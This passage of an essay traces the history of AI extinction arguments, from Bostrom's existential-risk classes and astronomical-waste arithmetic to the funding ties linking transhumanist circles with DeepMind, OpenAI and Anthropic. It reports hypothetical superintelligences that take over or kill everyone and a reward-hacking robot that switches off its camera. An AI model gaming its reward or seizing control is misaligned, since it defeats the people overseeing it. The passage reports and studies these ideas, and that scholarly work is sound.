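Torres accepts much of the extinction argument, and agrees that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone. But Torres disagrees that anyone could ever control one, and wants a permanent ban.

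Yudkowsky's statements partly support the charge. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he was not worried about "being replaced by a better organism", only that the organism would not be better. He told Faggella that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed their existence, though he added that people do not face this choice. His answer still repeats the idea of the Shiva-Singularity, more than twenty years later. Yudkowsky accepts premise 4 for the machines he expects companies to build, but not for every possible machine.

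Torres is wrong that the outcome is the same whether an AI kills everyone or people gradually choose to change themselves or to have children unlike themselves. In the first case, eight billion people lose their lives against their will, while in the second the species may end without anyone dying because of it. Someone who values *Homo sapiens* for its own sake can regret both outcomes, but only the first is a mass killing. In one of the conversations that Torres quotes, Yudkowsky saw a case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without enhancing their minds. Torres also emphasizes Yudkowsky's suggestion that people might leave the Earth as a park. Yudkowsky spoke of clearing humans off the planet, which is alarming if they would rather stay, but he did not say they would die.

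This reply works only if people can refuse, and Yudkowsky's position is less reassuring on this point. In the same conversation, he doubted whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones, and compared doing so to deliberately having a disabled child. If a future society turned that opinion into law, or made life impossible for unenhanced families, the species would end because some people had decided that others should not continue it. To keep the change voluntary, a society would have to protect people's freedom to have ordinary children as well as to remain unenhanced themselves.

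## How extinction came to mean the loss of a posthuman future

The fifth premise of the extinction argument is that the end of humanity would be a greater loss than almost any other. Those who hold this premise usually have in mind the loss of everyone who would otherwise have lived later. They consider that loss larger than the deaths of the eight billion people alive now, which would be terrible but which people could still weigh against war, disease and poverty. Scientists and philosophers with no interest in transhumanism made this case about nuclear weapons. Nick Bostrom then combined it with the hope that humanity's descendants would be posthuman. This made the possible loss far larger and meant that the loss could happen without anyone dying.

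### Nuclear war and future generations

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell distinguished between two losses in a nuclear war that ended the species, the deaths of everyone alive and the cancellation of every later generation. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated the second loss in a 1983 article about nuclear winter, the idea that smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the Earth. He assumed that humanity would otherwise last ten million years, with a stable population and lifespans of about a century, which gives some 500 trillion future people. He concluded that a war causing extinction would be about a million times worse than one that killed "only" hundreds of millions.

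The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known version at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people would say that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Utilitarians would regret the lost happiness of all the people who would have lived. Others would regret that the arts, the sciences and moral progress had barely begun, which is a reason that doesn't depend on the number of future people.

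None of this involves posthumans, computers or settlements in space, so premise 5 does not depend on transhumanism. The philosopher John Leslie had also written a book on the ethics of human extinction, *The End of the World* (1996), which Bostrom admired and relied on.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom first circulated his own paper among transhumanists. He presented it in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. The following month, Bostrom (2001) announced it on the Extropians' mailing list. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had started as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, published it in March 2002. He thanked Robin Hanson and Brian Atkins for comments, but also mentioned discussions with the ethicist Peter Singer, who was not part of the movement.

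Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. In his definition, the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The first half does not mention humans, and the second does not require any deaths. He divided these outcomes into four classes, borrowing two of the names from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men":

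| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | A superintelligence kills everyone while solving a mathematical problem, as in Yudkowsky's Riemann example |
| Crunch | Humans survive but can never become posthuman | A world government permanently halts technological progress |
| Shriek | Some beings become posthuman, but achieve only a small part of what was possible and desirable | A superintelligence takes over and carries out faulty goals |
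| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Artificial minds compete until none can afford art, play or perhaps even consciousness |

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability, though he offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth of eleven, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation in which people might unknowingly be living. It ranked just above an engineered virus. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. That estimate had no deadline and covered all four classes of disaster, so it was not a forecast of extinction by AI.

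Bostrom lists the same flawed machine under both bangs and shrieks, and one of his notes shows why the boundary between them is unclear. He considered a superintelligence that holds humanity back forever, and thought this would be a shriek unless the machine was too limited to count as "some form of posthumanity" itself. Another note defines posthumans as enhanced beings that "we might one day be able to become". By the first note, a machine that had wiped out humanity could be a posthuman civilisation, though a bad one, but by the second it would need some continuity with people. The paper therefore does not settle premise 4, which concerns whether machines could be rightful heirs.

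### A catastrophe in which nobody dies

One of Bostrom's crunches is "technological arrest", in which becoming posthuman is so difficult that nobody ever does it. A world where ordinary humans lived in peace for a million years would therefore count as an existential disaster. He concluded that without technology, humanity's chance of avoiding existential disaster was nil. This follows from his definition rather than from evidence about danger. The definition also means that permanently giving up advanced technology can never be safe.

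Émile Torres told Mindplex, an online magazine, that "existential risk" had originally meant anything that might prevent a posthuman civilisation. This misstates the definition, which begins with annihilation and otherwise refers only to "potential". But it is close to how Bostrom used the word "potential", since he described three of the four classes of risk in terms of posthumanity. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced posthumanity in the classification with "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve. This change removed the requirement that people alter their bodies, but a comfortable society that permanently stopped short of technological maturity would still count as a catastrophe. Someone who shares Parfit's concern for future generations can easily reject that judgement, because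 such a society would still have future generations.

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom also left open whether a desirable future has to include the many people now alive who would like to become posthuman themselves. If it does, even a smooth transition that took eighty years would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would be dead by then. He returned to this problem much later.

### The arithmetic of astronomical waste

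Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives the universe could support and how many humanity forgoes by settling it later. His main calculation runs as follows:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars.
2. Computers that used all the energy of one star might perform 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs about 10^17 at most.
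3. Each star could therefore run 10^25 digital minds, and the whole supercluster 10^38.
4. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay forgoes 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 lives per second.

A more cautious version excludes digital minds and allows ten billion biological people per star. The supercluster could then hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

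These numbers seem to tell a utilitarian to develop technology as fast as possible. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while an existential disaster loses all of it. Suppose that a civilisation would flourish at a steady rate for *T* years and has a probability *P* of getting that far. A delay of *d* years that raises this probability by *s* breaks even when

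(*P* + *s*) × (*T* − *d*) = *P* × *T*, so *d* = *sT*/(*P* + *s*).

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years, raising the chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent is worth a delay of 10 million years, and raising it from 50 to 51 per cent is worth nearly 20 million. Bostrom's own figure for a single percentage point was "over 10 million years". He therefore advised utilitarians to minimise existential risk and to treat speed as unimportant by comparison. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use the phrase for what humanity would lose by never expanding into space, although Bostrom's paper was about what it loses through delay.

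### What remains without each assumption

The number of lives per year cancels out of the formula because it multiplies both sides. The argument that safety matters more than speed therefore depends on how long the future would last, and does not require digital minds or settlements in space. If civilisation would end after 10,000 years anyway, the same percentage point would be worth a delay of only one or two centuries.

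The assumptions matter much more when people compare existential risk with other problems. The first two rows of this table extend Bostrom's 2003 figures over a billion years. The third uses his 2013 estimate for a population of a billion on Earth over a billion years.

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Expected gain from cutting the risk by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds throughout the supercluster | 10^45 | 10^43 lives |
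| Biological people throughout the supercluster | 10^30 | 10^28 lives |
| Future people on Earth only | 10^16 | 100 trillion lives |
| People alive today | 8 billion | 80 million lives |

*Philosophy Against the Present*, a critique of longtermism, points out that Bostrom's numbers grow enormously once he includes uploaded minds. In the table, uploaded minds add fifteen zeros. But even without them or any settlements in space, the expected gain is more than 10,000 times the present population.

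The largest change comes in the last row, which drops the assumption that creating happy people is good in the way that helping existing people is. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad only for people who exist. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that the six billion people then alive would lose an average of about 40 years each. He placed this loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and considered it very important but not overriding. Still, 80 million is more than the number of people who die in a year, so even a one per cent risk deserves serious effort on this view.

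The person-affecting view has its own problem, which Bostrom explained in a footnote. Almost any decision with large effects changes who meets whom and which children are born. The people alive in three centuries would therefore not have existed if the present generation had acted differently, so it is hard to explain, on this view, what is wrong with leaving them a poisoned planet. For this reason, many philosophers accept that future people matter, without agreeing that a world with more happy people is always better.

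Bostrom also showed how the person-affecting view could imply astronomical stakes. He thought it unreasonable to put the chance below one per cent that a singularity or a medical breakthrough would let some people now alive survive to enjoy the settled universe. If their lives could last billions of years, even a small chance would be worth a great deal. But in this argument speed matters too, because they have to survive until the technology arrives. The argument owes far more to transhumanism than Parfit's does.

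### Objections to the size of the stakes

Bostrom wrote that his conclusion would hold even with "some degree" of discounting, which counts later benefits for less. This is wrong for a constant annual rate. At just 0.001 per cent a year, a benefit ten million years away keeps less than one part in 10^43 of its value, and settling the supercluster would take more than ten million years even at the speed of light. Most utilitarians reject such discounting because pain hurts a person just as much if it comes later.

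Discounting for the chance that nobody will be around is harder to reject. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2023 that the stakes shrink dramatically if the risk stays high. Suppose every century brings a 20 per cent chance of extinction. A civilisation that survives this century can expect to last about five centuries, including this one, so removing this century's risk removes a 20 per cent chance of losing five centuries, which is worth one century. If the risk were 1 per cent, removing it for this century would remove a 1 per cent chance of losing a hundred centuries, which is also worth one century.

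Defenders reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will later fall almost to zero, perhaps because people will live on many worlds or because a friendly superintelligence will protect them. Either development would answer Thorstad's objection, but both are transhumanist hopes that need evidence of their own. Parfit's argument did not need transhumanism, but the larger figures often depend on transhumanist assumptions that the future will be both long and safe.

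Large numbers can also justify almost anything. With 10^45 lives at stake, cutting the risk by one part in 10^30 has a higher expected value than saving everyone now alive. Few people would accept this, and someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone doesn't need to, because the deaths of existing people are then reason enough to act.

In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods complain that people who study existential risk pay remarkably little attention to research on genocide and its prevention. Bostrom had called both world wars "mere ripples" for humankind as a whole, though he acknowledged that they were tragic for those affected. He had also written that scholars paid more attention to dung flies than to existential risks. Schuster and Woods searched JSTOR and found just over 100 results for "existential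 risk" but 66,809 for "human extinction". The second figure may include many papers that merely contain both words, but the difference suggests that the subject looked more neglected than it was because Bostrom had given it a new name.

### Expansion and caution

The first of the Extropians' principles was "boundless expansion". In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier describes how transhumanist ideas of the posthuman came to include preserving intelligence and civilisation over the long term, alongside revolutionary change and gradual, ethical enhancement. She distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative versions of these ideas.

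Bell and Taillandier trace the political consequences of this shift through Bostrom's work. The Extropians trusted markets, but Bostrom argued that markets would supply too little protection against existential risk, because everyone benefits from that protection whether or not they pay for it. He wanted states to cooperate, and in 2002 he wrote that a country might have to attack another to stop it from developing a technology that could destroy humanity. He also considered a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, which might be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. Bell and Taillandier see this as a form of rule by experts that leaves existing powers largely in place.

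Their account describes the politics more accurately than the goal. Bostrom still supported expansion, since he counted a permanent failure to achieve it as a catastrophe, but he wanted humanity to survive the attempt.

The sociologist Steve Fuller thought Bostrom had given up too much. In a 2015 essay for the IEET, a think tank Bostrom co-founded, he called existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats danger as a threat rather than an opportunity. Fuller preferred the attitude of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who planned for the world after a nuclear war. He thought a disaster that killed many people was much more likely than one that killed everyone, and that survivors might use the upheaval to make changes that ordinary politics would block. He also expected humans and machines to merge, and accused Bostrom of refusing to consider that a human mind might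 exist outside a human body.

The last charge is mistaken, because the 2002 paper discusses uploading at length and says it might be a better route to superintelligence than AI. Fuller's main examples all involve survivors who can adapt, but existential risks are by definition ones that nobody recovers from. He conceded that people who did not survive such a transition might see it differently.

### When to build superintelligence

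*Superintelligence* (2014) brought these stakes to a wide audience. Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10^58 lives if minds could be digital, or about 10^35 if they could not. A machine with the wrong goals could deprive humanity of that future. He compared people facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb" in a passage quoted in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*.

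But Bostrom did not argue in the book that superintelligence should never be built. In 2002 he had called its early arrival desirable, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could protect them from other dangers, especially nanotechnology. In 2014 he also noted that concern for existing people is a reason to build it sooner. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he spent most of a later interview with the website UnHerd on existential risk, then added that it would be a tragedy if people became so worried that they never built superintelligence. His book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considered what people would do with their lives if everything went well.

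Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, took up the question he had left open in 2002. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for as long as they lived, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the machine kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

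(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97 per cent.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent. The 97 per cent figure is not a recommendation, because in this model people must either build the machine immediately or never build it. In Bostrom's later models they can wait while the machine becomes safer, and the best delay is usually a few years or less unless the initial risk is very high.

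Suppose, for example, that the risk is 50 per cent and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. It also gives each person a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch, which lowers their overall chance of survival by about 1.25 points, because half of those people would have died in the launch anyway. So it is better to wait. After just under nine years, the risk falls to 20 per cent. The two effects of waiting another year are then 2 points each and cancel out, so there is no further reason to delay.

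Someone applying the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* to the same numbers would wait nearly 170 years, because each year of delay would lose only a billionth of a billion-year future. If other dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending that future each year, the wait would fall to about 37 years. The nine-year and 170-year waits rest on the same assumptions about AI and differ only in whether future people count.

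Bostrom summed up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks safety research will progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system, so they should often develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He also warned that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground, shift it to the military or turn into a permanent ban. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the recommended pause.

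The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the paper an argument for accelerationism and found that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Most people would refuse to risk their own lives at the odds the models allow. Bostrom noted that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, and he added a modest aversion to such gambles in his later models. A stronger aversion would lengthen the wait. The models also leave out the question of who may take the gamble on behalf of people who would rather not.

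*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is less of a reversal than it seems. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that anyone concerned only with existing people would have to balance speed against safety. In a preface to the paper's online version, he explained that he had also planned to analyse the question in terms of existential risk, but had left that for work that "might never get done". He added that the best overall timeline depends on factors the paper leaves out. His emphasis has shifted from the enormous number of people who might never live to the people who will die before superintelligence arrives.

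Bostrom has also become somewhat more hopeful about how AI is developing. In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’* (2026), he told Levy he was a "fretful optimist". In Watson's French interview, *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, he said that gradual progress had gone better than he might have feared, because it had produced systems that understand human concepts and had given people time to take the problem seriously. He also said that giving AI human values was far from a solved problem and that the risk remained considerable.

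## From mailing lists to AI companies and governments

Bostrom announced his 2001 paper on existential risks to the Extropians' mailing list. Twenty-two years later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. A fairly small number of people carried the argument from the mailing lists to the companies, and a few rich donors paid for much of their work.

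### Lists, institutes and early donors

The Singularity Institute started in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. That year Yudkowsky also opened a mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level four", the highest level on a scale he had devised for how strange a future a person could discuss calmly. SL4 was for people who already took superintelligence seriously, and its focus was narrower than that of the Extropians, who argued about everything from cryonics to taxes.

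In 2005 the institute moved to Silicon Valley, where it gained a much richer supporter in Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018), Thiel and Kurzweil started the yearly Singularity Summit under the institute's auspices in 2006. The *San Francisco Chronicle* called the first one a "coming-out party" for transhumanism.

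Blogs brought in other readers. Hanson and Yudkowsky started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, sponsored by the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford the year before. Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily about probability, self-deception and how to change one's mind, often using AI as his example. In 2009 he moved his essays to a new community site, LessWrong. People came to improve their reasoning, and many, as the educational group Globaia notes, concluded that the best use of a well-trained mind was to work on AI.

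Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in about 2009, arranged to meet him and became one of the field's main donors. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. That December the Singularity Institute sold its name and its summit to Singularity University, a business-minded school whose corporate founders included Google and Cisco. A month later the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People who feared the Singularity largely stopped using the word, which left it to those who wanted to hasten the event.

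These efforts were still small in 2011, when the institute's offices were four flats in Berkeley. Much more money and attention arrived after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter within weeks, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before. That month the new institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought people from the old mailing lists together with leading AI researchers, and *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the conference a landmark.

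The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, came late and had at first refused. The foundation spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and is the chief backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the foundation, explained why he would not recommend a grant to the Singularity Institute. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) reports that he agreed an unfriendly AI would be an existential risk. But he knew little about AI research, and few of the people who should have known more than he did endorsed the institute.

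By 2015, Bostrom's book and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had changed his mind. He thought that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. According to Taillandier and colleagues, Open Philanthropy gave more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research from 2016 to 2023, including $14 million to MIRI.

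The subject also became easier for ordinary computer scientists to work on. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In the 2016 paper, Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five colleagues turned the worry into five technical problems. One was "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing its task. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. This is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's mannequin problem, and a researcher could study it without holding any view on the Singularity.

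### DeepMind

Shane Legg, who had warned Yudkowsky about excessive caution in 2008, belonged to these circles before he co-founded DeepMind. He and his former employer Ben Goertzel had popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch in 2008.

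On Halloween 2009, Legg spoke to about 50 people at a meeting of a London transhumanist group. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported that Legg ended the talk by imagining many groups building AI modelled on the brain. Those with promising results would get access to the largest supercomputers, where a program of almost human ability might suddenly become superintelligent. Legg expected that nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI by then. A year later he was helping to run one such group. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

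Legg had met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former designer of computer games, at University College London in 2009, according to TIME. The journalist Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis then spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit because he wanted a minute with Thiel. Hassabis spoke there in August 2010, and the company later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear of AI, since he had said at the previous year's summit that his greatest worry was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive.

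Other investors were more worried. Musk put money into DeepMind after Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars, where Musk hoped to build a refuge. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) write in *Ego, fear and money* that he wanted to be closer to the technology. Tallinn also invested, though less than people often assume. He posted a correction in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, explaining that his fund had missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

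Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. Hodson reports that in the year before the sale, the two companies signed an agreement that would put any AGI under the control of an ethics board. One source told him that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. Legg went on to lead DeepMind's work on AGI safety.

The singularity movement gave DeepMind a public platform and its first large investor. The company's methods came from neuroscience and university research on machine learning, and Google had started its own neural-network project in 2011. The movement's support for DeepMind is well documented, but nobody can say how much later comparable AI systems would have arrived without it.

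### OpenAI and Anthropic

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's book. In May he e-mailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the message public. Metz and colleagues place Musk's quarrel with Larry Page about humanity's successors at Musk's birthday party that July. If that date is right, the quarrel came after Altman had proposed a rival to Google's AI effort, though it may have hardened Musk's resolve.

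Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges from donors who included Thiel. It received much less. OpenAI later said that Musk gave under $45 million and other donors gave a little over $90 million, including $30 million from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky joined the board as part of that grant.

Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He was probably teasing an opponent, but his 2015 blog post supports the claim about OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise traces OpenAI's founding to the "doomer" canon.

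Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud, supplied most of the $580 million raised in the next. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said that very powerful AI might come soon, that researchers could test many safety methods only on the most capable models, and that a company with such models could influence how the industry and governments behaved.

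The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned in much the same way. Somebody will build the machine, as Vinge had argued in 1993, so a careful group should get there first or at least take part. Whether this reduces the danger depends on what one more competitor does to everyone else. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if one of the existing companies wins, *b* the risk if the careful newcomer wins, and *p* the newcomer's chance of winning. Let *d* be the risk the newcomer adds by making everybody hurry. Joining helps only if

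*p* × (*a* − *b*) > *d*.

Suppose that *a* is 50 per cent, *b* is 40 per cent and *p* is one in four. The newcomer then lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. If its arrival also speeds up the race enough to add 3 points, everyone is worse off, even though the newcomer is the most careful. Safety research that it shares with its rivals would lower *d* and could even make it negative. Founders are badly placed to judge these numbers because they are likely to overrate both their own care and their chance of winning.

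Critics think *d* was large. According to the subheading of the newspaper article by Metz and colleagues, reprinted in ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), the people most afraid of AI decided to build it themselves, and then "distrust fueled a spiraling competition". Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" by destroying an early spirit of cooperation. Even Tallinn told the news site Semafor in 2023 that he was not sure Anthropic, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work.

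People who warn about the dangers of AI have continued to start AI companies. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in July he launched his own AI company, xAI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) recounts that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had become afraid that the technology could wipe out humanity. In 2024 he left and co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence.

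### Scholarly accounts of the safety movement

Mollie Gleiberman, a development researcher at the University of Antwerp, thinks the concern with safety was largely a way to sell the technology. *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023) calls the effective altruism movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. In her account, transhumanists who wanted academic respect began to distance themselves from the Extropians in the late 1990s. In 2002 James Hughes advised them to drop their elitist, anarcho-capitalist image and support government action to make new technologies safe and widely available. They then presented their aims as humanitarian, either promising to save lives, for example by curing ageing, or warning of existential risks.

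Effective altruism, she argues, completed the change. Newcomers joined to buy mosquito nets for poor countries, and those who became more involved were taught longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter most. The movement's leaders protected the project from criticism by admitting the dangers of AI before others could raise them. They also treated superintelligence as inevitable, so the only remaining question was how to build it well.

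Gleiberman relies on published writings and grant records, which show convincingly that the same people and goals recur. She also argues that safety research and research on making AI more capable work like a "good cop/bad cop routine", because both lead towards AGI. One of her examples is Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist. He and a colleague received $1,145,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2018 for AI safety work, and he later co-founded a company that makes robots to replace warehouse workers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a stronger example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg and Dario Amodei, published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT, which started the present commercial race.

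Her claim about strategy is harder to accept. Hughes and Yudkowsky were quarrelling the same year Hughes gave his advice. Yudkowsky had given up his rush to superintelligence by early 2003, well before effective altruism existed. Karnofsky's refusal in 2011 also makes little sense if the movement's funders were already carrying out a transhumanist plan. And since 2023 MIRI has campaigned for an international halt to work on smarter-than-human AI, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy of promoting it.

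Taillandier and colleagues found a more divided movement. Their section on AI draws on about 60 interviews, mostly from 2016 to 2021, with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism. One researcher at Bostrom's institute supported Gleiberman's view, calling effective altruism "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense". But a graduate student said he at first rejected the case for AI safety because it conflicted with what he knew about machine learning, and accepted it only after considering the moral importance of future people. An Open Philanthropy researcher described a "disconnect" between leaders who had turned to existential risk and the rest of the community. On this evidence, effective altruists disagreed openly as they took up AI safety, and some never accepted it as the priority.

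In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and politics, and four colleagues asked how the AI safety community sustains itself. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and study four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus club, takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risk, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums that led to the job. Until late 2022, Bankman-Fried's Future Fund paid for many of the community's projects.

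According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues also noted that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group had a large influence on policy. Ties within the community could be close. Open Philanthropy's notice of its OpenAI grant disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother, who worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers publish enough of their work for outsiders to check it.

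The prizes do not fit the picture of a closed group well. In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could greatly change its estimates of the danger from AI, in either direction. The fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's business before it could pay.

*Mind the Gap!* analysed more than 6,000 papers and found that AI safety researchers work mostly apart from AI ethics researchers, who are more concerned with present harms such as discrimination. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, safety researchers avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field has since broadened, partly in response to such criticism, to include more work on governance and on how AI behaves within larger systems.

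AI companies have adopted some of the community's priorities. They publish safety frameworks that set out when a company must act against a danger, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) traces these frameworks to the community's focus on catastrophe. It objects that companies designed the rules internally, without consulting the public, and that the rules don't cover harms such as racism.

### Russell, Hinton and Bengio

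Some of the best-known people who now warn about extinction came from mainstream computer science, and they could draw on a warning much older than the Extropians. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer as machines grew more capable.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, uses the same essay in *Human Compatible* (2019). Wiener had advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted. Russell argues that they can never be sure. He faults his field for defining success as achieving a fixed objective as fully as possible, because a more capable machine then does more damage if the objective is wrong. He proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and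 therefore have a reason to accept correction. Yudkowsky had suggested something similar in 2001.

Russell had links to the singularitarians. The 2009 edition of his textbook discussed Friendly AI, and in April 2014 he, Tegmark and others warned in a widely read article that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever". Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch his research centre in 2016. But his main argument is about standard practice in AI and doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or a posthuman future.

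Geoffrey Hinton, who did much to develop neural networks, had known the argument for years. In 2015 *The New Yorker* reported a conversation in which Bostrom asked him why he continued his research if he expected people to misuse it. Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". At the time, he thought machines with human-level ability were many decades away.

Hinton changed his mind in early 2023, while comparing computers with brains. Thousands of copies of a neural network can each train on different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging the strengths of their connections, which is far faster than people explaining things to one another in words. He also noticed that large language models held much more knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. He concluded that digital intelligence might be the better kind, and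 left Google that May to speak freely.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, has said he had read Russell's book and thought the problem was real but distant. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 persuaded him that human-level AI might come within 5 to 20 years. He has also written about how hard it was to accept that his life's work might endanger his children and young grandson.

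None of the three had to share the transhumanists' hopes to become alarmed. But their support for the whole argument is less independent, because each had met some version of it beforehand. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio added their own judgement of the technology, which bears mostly on premise 1. To explain why such machines would be dangerous, they use much the same reasoning about instrumental convergence as Omohundro and Bostrom.

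### Public statements and official adoption

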